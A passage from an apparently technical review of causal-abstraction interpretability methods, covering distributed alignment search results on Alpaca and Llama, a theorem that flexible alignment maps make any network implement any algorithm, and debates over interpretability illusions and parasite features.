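Later in 2023, the same group applied the method to a much larger model in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues). The model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and which Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars and 3.50 dollars, and asked the model to say yes or no to whether the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time.

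Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. For each, they tested seven of the model's 32 layers, at every position from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They also tested the position just before the amount, where no variable that depends on the amount could exist yet. Their version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns both the rotation and the number of coordinates each variable needs.

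| What the algorithm computes on the way to the answer | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range, to compare with the amount | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself, as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

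The first two algorithms can both be true of Alpaca, because the first is a coarser version of the second that leaves the upper limit to the final step. Their scores can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. Their high scores were concentrated at a few places: around layer 10, shortly after the amount, and later at the last position, while the scores for the other two algorithms were spread thinly over all positions. I put more weight on that contrast than on the exact scores, since 70 percent against a baseline of 60 is hard to interpret by itself.

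The matches also carried over to new conditions. A rotation that Wu and colleagues learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 94 percent on that range and 95 percent on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the score by only a few points. A version of LLaMA with random weights reached an IIA of up to 69 percent during training, which is about the score for always giving the most common answer. Its score fell to zero on all of these checks.

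Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search proves little. DAS can miss a variable that the model represents non-linearly, and it can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of.

### The state of play

Alpaca is long out of date. For some time, each new method also came with its own tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One half of it measures how well different methods locate a given variable in models such as Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and Google's Gemma-2 2B.

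In one task, the model answers multiple-choice science questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct answer in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. The source input has its correct answer at a different position and uses different letters, so that the effects of the two variables can be separated. If the correct answer is third in the source input, swapping the position variable should make the model output the third letter in the base input's list. Swapping the letter variable should make it output the letter of the source input's correct answer, even if that letter isn't in the base input's list.

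The methods differ in the coordinates they offer. DAS learns its own. The others use the model's individual units, the directions along which hidden states vary most (principal components), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks each hidden state into a large number of features, few of them active at once. For these three, a second procedure learns which coordinates to swap. The simplest method swaps the entire hidden state. These are the IIA scores for Llama-3.1, in percent:

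| Coordinates | Answer position, average over layers | Answer position, best layer | Continent of a city, average over layers | Continent of a city, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 | 84 | 75 | 83 |
| Individual units | 69 | 82 | 68 | 80 |
| Principal components | 72 | 83 | 62 | 74 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 55 | 67 | 64 | 72 |
| Whole hidden state | 47 | 72 | 53 | 62 |

DAS had the best average on nearly every variable, though all methods did poorly on the carried digit in addition. Mueller and colleagues do not find its lead surprising, since only DAS uses the proposed algorithm to construct its coordinates. They treat its scores as a target for methods that don't use it. It is more surprising that sparse autoencoder features did no better than single units, since researchers developed these features because single units are hard to interpret. Well-chosen sets of units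 came within a few points of DAS at the best layer, so units work better in practice than one would expect from the argument from rotations.

In a follow-up competition, one team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average score for the continent variable in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 percent. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), who report this result in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model does not contain.

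The most detailed recent use of DAS is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model places months around a circle, so one would expect it to move six steps around that circle, as in the "clock" method for modular addition. It could instead add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into February. Both algorithms give the same answer to every such question.

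Feucht and colleagues first used DAS to locate the addition. Until just before the feedforward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with an IIA above 95 percent. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and they could swap the resulting month almost perfectly. They found the same change at that layer for weekdays, hours and plain addition, although they had trained DAS separately on each task.

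To tell the two algorithms apart, the researchers copied the subspace for the result from one task into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting outputs that were 100 too high, the model gave the expected number in over 60 percent of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both correspond to March. Both sums would have the same position on a circle of twelve months, so this is strong evidence that the model uses ordinary addition.

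They also found that the model's addition depends mostly on 28 units in the feedforward part of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the units there. Setting these units to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the others in that part of the layer to zero cut it only to 86 percent. The model applies a non-linear function to each of these units separately, so the argument that one can rotate a layer without changing anything does not hold for them. No single unit holds the sum, however. Each responds in a repeating pattern, for instance to every fifth or every tenth sum, and units with the same period jointly determine the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. The findings cover one model and only questions that count forwards, and they do not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

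### Patching and scrubbing

Two other common techniques, activation patching and causal scrubbing, fit the same framework. Many researchers use "activation patching" to mean interchange interventions, setting activations to zero, or adding noise to them. Patching studies often measure only how much a component affects the output, without proposing an algorithm. In the terms of causal abstraction, they test a very simple algorithm with a single variable between input and output. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and co-authors proposed in 2022, starts from a full hypothesis and swaps activations in ways that should not change the output if the hypothesis is right. For example, if h1 and h2 in the hand-built network carry only B1, we can replace their values (1, 0) with (0, 1), since the first pair differs in both cases. The output should stay the same, and it does. A hypothesis that omits information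 the network uses will usually fail, because the swaps scramble that information.

### Building the structure in

All of these methods leave the network's weights unchanged. One can instead fix in advance which units should match which variable and train the network until they do. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this interchange intervention training. Its loss has the same form as that of the later DAS, but training adjusts the network's weights rather than the rotation. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network.

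Their smallest example is another network for "both inputs are 1":

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

y = h1 + h2 − 1

The network gives the correct output on all four inputs, but its IIA is 81.25 percent. For example, with base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 0), swapping h1 gives y = 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, or "false", while the algorithm outputs "true". One training step on such a failure shifted the weights slightly and raised IIA to 100 percent without changing any of the network's ordinary outputs.

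In a larger experiment, Geiger and colleagues used images made of four handwritten digits. The digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. They left certain combinations out of the training data, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and tested the network on those. Ordinary training gave 99 percent accuracy on the training data and 0 percent on the test. With interchange intervention training, test accuracy rose to 94 percent, and IIA rose from 21 to 95 percent. Test accuracy was again close to zero without swaps between different corners of the image, which force the network to represent a digit the same way wherever it appears. The simpler method of creating new training images by exchanging corners did almost as well, at 91 percent.

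Training a structure into a network is useful for checking search methods because the right answer is known, but it is no evidence about what other networks learn by themselves. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" using a known set of internal connections, then tested whether various methods could identify those connections. The best method scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Patching each connection separately scored 0.28, although it measures every effect exactly and so might be expected to be the most accurate. Mueller and colleagues suggest it scored poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of changing one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together.

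## If any mapping is allowed, does every network implement every algorithm?

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations of a hidden state, but Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation lets us re-express a network's variables with any invertible function before we look for the algorithm. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much of this freedom a theory of computation can allow, because with too much, every claim about what a system computes is true.

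### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of finitely many states and has a rule for which state comes next. For example, a machine might alternate between two states, A and B. The exact physical state of a rock warming in the sun changes from second to second, so over four seconds the rock passes through four states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we map r1 and r3 to A, and r2 and r4 to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. We can construct such a mapping for any other sequence of states, so on this argument the rock implements every finite-state automaton.

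John Searle argued in 1992 that physics alone does not settle which symbols a physical state stands for, because the same state can have incompatible readings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) repeats a recent example in which someone could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a series of stock prices, and nothing about the voltage makes either reading the correct one.

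David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that mappings like Putnam's meet too weak a requirement. The mapping for the rock covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a real implementation must also match the machine in cases that didn't occur, such as the rock starting in state B. Chalmers also required the machine's state to have several components, each matched to its own part of the physical system, with the parts affecting one another as the components do.

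Constructive abstraction includes both requirements, because interventions test what would have happened and each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables. But Chalmers's reply to Putnam works only if something determines what the parts of the system are, and an arbitrary alignment map lets us make up new parts.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom brings the problem back. Their theorem concerns any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions. For every such pair, there is an alignment map, made up of one invertible function per layer, under which all interchange interventions on the network and the algorithm match exactly. The assumptions are:

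- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts qualify, and so do images whose pixels take a fixed set of values.
- Distinct inputs produce distinct hidden states at every layer.
- Every output can be reached from every layer. For each possible output, some hidden state makes the rest of the network prefer that output to all others.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
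- The network and the algorithm give the same output on every input.

The second assumption fails for the hand-built equality network, which has the same hidden state on (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), but it is more plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1 if it has random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third assumption can fail in principle for models with a large vocabulary, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

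Because of the last assumption, the theorem applies to algorithms that give the same outputs for the same inputs and differ only in their internal steps, so it does not show that a network trained to add also multiplies. Any network that solves the equality task on zeros and ones and meets the other assumptions therefore implements the equality circuit, the circuit that counts ones and the circuit that compares the crossed pairs.

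### How to build the map

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the equality task by counting the ones in the input and checking whether the total is even, and has a three-unit layer that takes a different combination of values on each of the sixteen inputs. We want to give this layer new coordinates under which the network implements the equality circuit. The first coordinate will stand for B1 (whether the first pair matches), the second for B2 (whether the second pair matches), and the third is spare. We number the inputs by reading them as binary, so (1, 0, 1, 1) is input 11 and (0, 0, 0, 1) is input 1.

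1. Map the hidden state of each input n to the point (n, n, n). Every coordinate now identifies the whole input by itself, so we can look up B1 from the first coordinate and B2 from the second.
2. Take input 11 as the base and input 1 as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (1, 11, 11). No input produces this point, so we are free to choose which hidden state it stands for.
3. Work out what the circuit would answer. The first pair of input 1 matches, so B1 is 1. The second pair of input 11 matches, so B2 is 1, and the answer is "yes". Pick a hidden state that no input produces and from which the network answers "yes", and let (1, 11, 11) stand for it.
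4. Do the same for every other mixture, using a different hidden state each time. There are 16³ = 4,096 points in all, and 16 of them belong to the inputs themselves, which leaves 4,080 choices. Then extend the map to the rest of the space so that it is invertible everywhere.

Even with infinitely many inputs, the fourth step never runs out of hidden states, because a network's output changes continuously with its hidden state. If one hidden state clearly produces "yes", so does every state in a small region around it. That region contains uncountably many states, which is enough because there are only countably many mixtures. For an algorithm whose variables occupy several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to pass information on.

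The construction also shows why the network and the algorithm must agree on ordinary inputs. We can choose a hidden state for a mixture, but the point (11, 11, 11) has to stand for the state that input 11 produces, and the network's output for that state is already fixed.

Under this map, the network passes every interchange intervention for the equality circuit, although it never compares the two members of a pair. Whoever builds the map does all the comparing, in the third step. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because the map depends on perfect knowledge of both the hidden states and the rest of the network. They prove that such a map exists, and they investigated separately, by experiment, whether training on a limited number of examples could find one.

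### Two algorithms in one network

In these experiments, Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search with three classes of maps. The first leaves the coordinates unchanged, so the search is over sets of individual units. The second allows all orthogonal matrices, which include reflections as well as rotations. The third uses RevNets, which are invertible neural networks that can express more complicated functions with more layers.

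The clearest result comes from networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two does too. The first algorithm computes two variables, whether pairs one and two both match and whether pairs two and three both match, then checks whether either is true. The second computes whether pair two matches and whether at least one of pairs one and three matches, then checks whether both are true. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build the first algorithm into a network's second layer. From that layer on, rotations gave an IIA of nearly 100 percent for the first algorithm and about 75 percent for the second, while RevNets gave nearly 100 percent for both. When they built in the second algorithm instead, rotations gave about 65 percent for the first, and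 RevNets again gave almost perfect scores for both.

Here, the more flexible maps erased a difference that the experimenters had built in. They also erased a difference between layers in the original equality task, where the objects are random vectors. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality variables dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer uses those variables by then. With RevNets, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers.

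But flexible maps did not make every algorithm fit. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50 percent with all three map classes. Sutter and colleagues found no two identical hidden states among 1.28 million inputs in any of ten repetitions, so the network had not lost the information. But training had moved some of the states closer together. In the third layer, the closest pair of states that agreed on both equality variables was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair that disagreed, compared with about twice as close in the input. The RevNet reached over 99 percent on its training data when it had 1,000 examples, but no more than 55 percent when it had 1.28 million. The map described by the theorem probably exists here, but it was too complicated for a RevNet of that size.

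### Perfect scores from random models

In the equality task, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

For language models, the task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable recording whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on the middle layer of four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout their training. The models had between 31 and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger ones learned the task. With RevNets, the randomly initialised versions of all four models scored 100 percent, and the two smaller models scored lower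 after training.

These results are compatible with the theorem, which requires the network to solve the task, because IIA, as Sutter and colleagues compute it, covers only runs with a swap. They report accuracy on ordinary runs separately. After a swap, the hidden state is usually a mixture that no sentence produces, and the map can determine what it stands for. Swapping a sentence's coordinates with its own would change nothing, and the random model would give its usual useless answer. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the random model by the exact definition, and the model's perfect score is not an instance of the theorem. The practical danger goes further than the theorem, because a flexible map can supply a skill that the network lacks.

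These scores come from test sentences that were not in the map's training set, but the same names appeared in both sets. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. The fully trained model still scored 100 percent with a RevNet and fairly high with a rotation. The random model's map had probably memorised which hidden states make the model output each name. In a trained model, the later layers can produce a new name from the context, so the map has less to memorise.

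The complexity of the map needed also falls as a model learns. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right around training step 3,000. RevNets with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every snapshot, including the random one, and those with four layers did so except for a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The simplest map that works therefore provides information about the network that the most powerful map's score does not. The pattern did not appear in every training run. Of five other runs of the same model, one never learned the task, and in another the researchers found no good match after training even with a RevNet, which they attribute mainly to a lack of tuning.

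### A circuit that never computes B2

One can reproduce the problem without infinite sets or trained maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard do so with the second equality circuit described earlier, in which D1 records whether the first pair matches and C copies D2, the answer to the whole task. No variable records whether the second pair matches, yet we can recover that information by comparing D1 with D2:

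| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | Is D1 equal to D2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| matches | differs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differs | matches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differs | differs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. So we can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This change of variables is invertible, since D2 is 1 exactly when the new B1 and B2 are equal. In the new variables, the second circuit is the original equality circuit.

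The drawback is that intervening on the new variables can require giving an old variable a new function, not just a fixed value. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1, and D2 and C are 0. Fixing D1 at 0 has no effect on C, which is why the second circuit failed the test earlier. But fixing the new B1 at 0 must leave B2 depending on the second pair as before, so we have to fix D1 at 0 and also give D2 a new function, which outputs 1 if A3 and A4 differ and 0 if they match. D2 and C then become 1, as in the original circuit. Similarly, fixing B2 at 1 means making D2 copy D1, whatever the inputs are.

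The intervention on B1 adds a part that compares just A3 and A4, which the original wiring doesn't have. Whether the second circuit "really" implements the equality circuit therefore depends on whether we accept such rewiring as an intervention on a single variable.

### The reply from control and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and call it an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones, but they do not conclude that implementation is an empty notion. They compare the theorem to results that theorists usually welcome, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results let us infer something about a system's inside from its success at a task. One could similarly read Sutter and colleagues' proof as a recipe for finding, given any network that does the task and any algorithm for it, which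 manipulations of the network have the effects of changing the algorithm's variables.

Those manipulations can also change one variable without changing the others, and the variables stand for things that people understand, such as whether two shapes are the same. On the interventionist view of causation, a causal explanation is good if it lets us answer "what if this had been different?" and control the outcome. Geiger, Harding and Icard are therefore inclined to say that abstraction under some invertible map is sufficient as well as necessary for implementation, at least when we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour.

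They grant that many people will still feel that the second circuit doesn't implement the first, and they attribute this feeling to another purpose of explanation, which is to predict what a system will do in new situations. Such predictions are useful because we usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and tasks such as summarising a text have no precise boundary. Suppose a child can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying that she runs the equality circuit. We should then expect her to judge pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down, because she can reuse the comparison she already makes. A child who had learned the answers the way the second circuit does would have no separate comparison to reuse.

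On this view, we should prefer maps that follow how the system works, because only those will still fit new inputs. This could justify preferring linear maps, and Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an experiment in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's answers on unfamiliar inputs. They add that the right restriction may depend on how a system learns, and so may differ between brains and artificial networks.

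The argument from control is the weaker half of this reply. In the network that counts ones, the intervention on B1 works because somebody looked up the circuit's answer for each of 4,080 mixtures. The same table would give the same control over any device with a "yes" state and a "no" state. The control is real, but it doesn't show what the device does when nobody intervenes, which is what people usually want to know when they ask which algorithm a network runs.

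Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that such maps may be too hard to find in practice, and report that Sutter and colleagues could not extract them from networks with several layers. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect scores in all three layers of the equality network, although the failure with the first object's identity fits the suggestion.

The argument from prediction has better support, some of it from the critics' own experiments. Changing the names distinguished the trained Pythia model from the random one when the ordinary test set had not. But a fresh sample of the same kind of input is not enough. In the tasks with pairs of objects, the objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test set was new to the map, yet the RevNets still scored almost perfectly for an algorithm the network had not been trained to use. Researchers therefore have to choose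 how the new inputs should differ from the old ones, and a map that passes one such test may fail another.

### The dilemma over linear maps

The theorem does not apply to rotations because they have too few adjustable parameters. A rotation of a layer with sixteen units has 120 adjustable angles, however many inputs there are, so it cannot send each mixture to a hidden state of our choosing. A perfect score is therefore not guaranteed in advance, although even a linear map can find a match that works through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

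The restriction makes sense only if networks store their variables linearly. If some variables are non-linear, rotations will miss them, and maps powerful enough to find them may also find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. For example, the competition entry that added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search scored higher, but the score alone doesn't show whether the gain comes from the language model or from the map.

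A good deal of evidence supports linearity. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and the truth of statements. The architecture also gives a reason to expect linearity, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous one and can therefore easily use information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption about brains. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

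However, Sutter and colleagues point out that networks compute non-linear functions, so what is inside them need not all be linear. They cite a 2021 study by White and co-authors in which non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. This result is evidence about what the hidden states contain, but it does not show that the models use the information in that form. The recurrent networks that store the items of a sequence at different magnitudes are a stronger counterexample, but they are small and their task was artificial.

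Some apparent counterexamples are compatible with linearity. The circle of months and the helix on which language models place numbers are two examples, since both fit into a few dimensions. The first researchers to study Othello-GPT reported a non-linear representation of the board, but later work found a linear one by describing each square as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. So whether a network stores something linearly can depend on which variable we ask about.

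The methods described here can't easily settle the matter, because a search limited to rotations can find only variables that rotations can reach. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing map classes on the same network. In the Pythia model, the scores for rotations rose with the model's skill, while the scores for large RevNets were nearly perfect throughout. They therefore lean towards the linear hypothesis for that task, but admit that they can't make this intuition a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task.

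Researchers who used probes faced the same choice some years earlier. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned, while a simple one may miss information that is there. They proposed remedies such as checking whether the probe can also learn arbitrary labels, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but they never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think a variable is encoded linearly, and otherwise weighing the score against the complexity of the map.

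### More than one true answer

Restricting the map class does not guarantee a single answer either. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and co-authors showing that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces of it.

Two algorithms can fit the same network without conflicting, as the coarser and finer algorithms for Alpaca do, and two matching subspaces may simply hold copies of the same information. But when the algorithms divide the computation in incompatible ways, as the two algorithms for three pairs of objects do, a high score for one is no evidence against the other. Sutter and colleagues could distinguish those two using rotations only because they tested both, so someone who claims that a network runs one algorithm rather than another needs to specify the other algorithm and test it with the same class of maps.

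## Can a network pass the test through a mechanism it does not use?

A high score can be misleading even under a rotation, where the triviality theorem does not apply, because the network may respond to a swapped hidden state through connections that play no part in its normal computation. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often this happens and when it matters.

### Waking a dormant pathway

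Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2·h2 + h3

The signal passes through h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h2 could change the output but is dormant, because it is zero on every input.

For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the states in the plane of h1 and h2 are (1, 0) and (5, 0). Swapping the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives the sum h1 + h2 its source value, 5, and keeps the difference h1 − h2 at its base value, 1, so the new state is (3, 2). Since h3 is still 1, the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if the diagonal represented x. But the output stays at 1 if we swap h1 alone, h2 alone, or both units in full. The diagonal swap works only because it turns a difference in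 h1 into a change in h2.

Large models have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, the feedforward part of each layer combines 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations affect nothing later. Earlier work had studied how the model does indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives something. It had traced the information about which name came first to attention heads, and had found no significant contribution from the feedforward part of layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction for this information in that feedforward part, and another in the main hidden state after layer 8. The table shows what percentage of the model's lead for the right name, measured in log scores, disappeared after a swap. Above 100 percent,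 the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What is swapped | Feedforward part of layer 8 | Main hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

For the main hidden state, "disconnected" means not read by the three attention heads that do most of the name copying. In the left column, as in the small network, swapping one direction has an effect and swapping everything has none. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feedforward weights with random numbers. They regard the direction in the main hidden state as faithful because its effect barely depends on a disconnected part.

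### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the first kind of result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject that term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see nothing wrong with a direction that lies partly in the disconnected space, because there is no reason to expect the states that inputs produce to lie entirely outside that space.

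Their example is h3 in the copying network, which both sides accept as the true carrier of the signal. The output depends only on 2·h2 + h3, so lowering h2 by 1 and raising h3 by 2 changes nothing. h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with this disconnected direction, (0, -1, 2). Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 is also an illusion by the test in the second row of the table.

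The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, the output is 5 and the discrepancy disappears, although Wu and colleagues expected it to grow. But the diagonal direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, so the objection still holds after the correction. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer lets the diagonal play the role of h3. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

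The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result and count it as a failure to find anything, because the right name's lead over the wrong one can halve without changing the answer, as when its probability falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components carry this signal, and that three of them with such an effect would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also used a similar direction to make GPT-2 XL answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other fact. None of this evidence shows that a direction can reach a high IIA on new inputs through a mechanism the network doesn't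 use.

### Hidden states that no input produces

The diagonal swap produces the state (3, 2, 1) and swapping h3 produces (1, 0, 5). No input produces either state, so an objection to the diagonal swap on that ground would apply equally to swapping h3. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask when such departures from a network's normal states do harm.

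Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that if the normal region is convex, some swap of coordinates produces a state outside it, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested DAS and two other methods on language models, and all three produced states further from the normal ones than chance would explain.

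A departure from normal states can be harmless. Suppose the output depends only on the sign of the second coordinate, and the two coordinates rise together, so that normal states include (1, 1) and (3, 3). Copying the second coordinate of (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1). No input produces this state, but its second coordinate is still positive, so the output stays the same.

The disc example becomes harmful if we add a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the two coordinates. Inside the disc, a + b is never more than about 1.41, so the unit always outputs zero. At (1, 1), which is outside the disc, it outputs 0.5. If that pushes the network towards the predicted answer, the hypothesis passes its test because of a unit that is never active on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give a similar example in four dimensions, where the intervention adds the average difference between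 two classes. They extend it to show that an intervention can look safe in one context and change the answer in another, and nobody can test every context.

The dormant unit that the swap activates is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answer, but not for someone who claims only that the swap controls the answer. Grant and colleagues therefore add a penalty to DAS for swapped states that lie far from normal states with the intended values. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to normal without lowering IIA. In an artificial classification task, it also improved results on classes outside the training set. They stress that smaller departures reduce the risk without eliminating it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

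### Two working directions, wrongly joined

A swap can mislead even without a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding one unit to a competent language model. The unit is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before, but a test can still suggest that gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

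Let the first coordinate be the new unit, and let the second be a direction that the model really uses for verb number, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". "The man next to the counter" might lie at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" at (1, −0.5). The model correctly continues both with "is". Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the woman's sentence into the man's changes the sum of the man's coordinates to 0.5 and leaves their difference at −0.5. The result is (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model continues with "is".

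Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, to a steering direction, which changes the output, even though the two are unrelated in the network's own computation. Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case. More generally, the steering direction can be one that the model uses routinely, for instance in sentences about "the keys". The swapped state may then look ordinary, and measuring how far it departs from normal states may not reveal the problem. The discriminative direction can also have a real use, such as choosing between "he" and "she". This objection therefore differs from the one Wu and colleagues answered, which was that a swap exploits disconnected space.

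The weak point is that Sutter and colleagues do not formally define "nothing to do with each other". They treat either of two signs as sufficient: the directions concern unrelated properties of language or arithmetic, or moving along one doesn't affect where the other changes the output.

### When a joining map exists

A rotation has to add the source's value back along the same direction from which it took that value. An invertible linear map is freer. It can measure the difference between source and base along one direction, multiply it by a factor, and add it along another. Sutter and colleagues prove that some such map makes an algorithm with one two-valued variable pass every interchange intervention if these conditions hold:

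- A discriminative direction puts the hidden states of the two classes of input on opposite sides, with a gap between them.
- A steering direction gives the output that the algorithm predicts for one value of the variable when the state lies far enough one way, and the output for the other value when it lies far enough the other way.
- The two directions are not parallel, and the states within each class lie close enough together along the discriminative direction, compared with their distance from the points at which steering takes effect.

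The last condition ensures that a suitable factor exists. In symbols, it requires

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2·δ_disc).

The ratio on the right is the factor needed to push every state across when source and base belong to different classes. In it, δ_steer is the distance at which steering takes effect, ε_max is the furthest any normal state lies along the steering direction, and 2·δ_disc is the gap between the classes. The ratio on the left is the factor beyond which a swap within one class might change the output by accident. In it, ε_gap is the smallest distance from a normal state to a steering threshold, and ε_spread is the largest difference within a class.

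None of these conditions requires the network to use the variable. Like the triviality theorem, this one requires the network and the algorithm to give the same output on unaltered inputs, although Sutter and colleagues do not list that condition. The gender rule violates it, because the model correctly continues the woman's sentence with "is". The rule can pass the swaps between genders, but it is not an exact abstraction of the model.

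### Gender and verb number in Pythia

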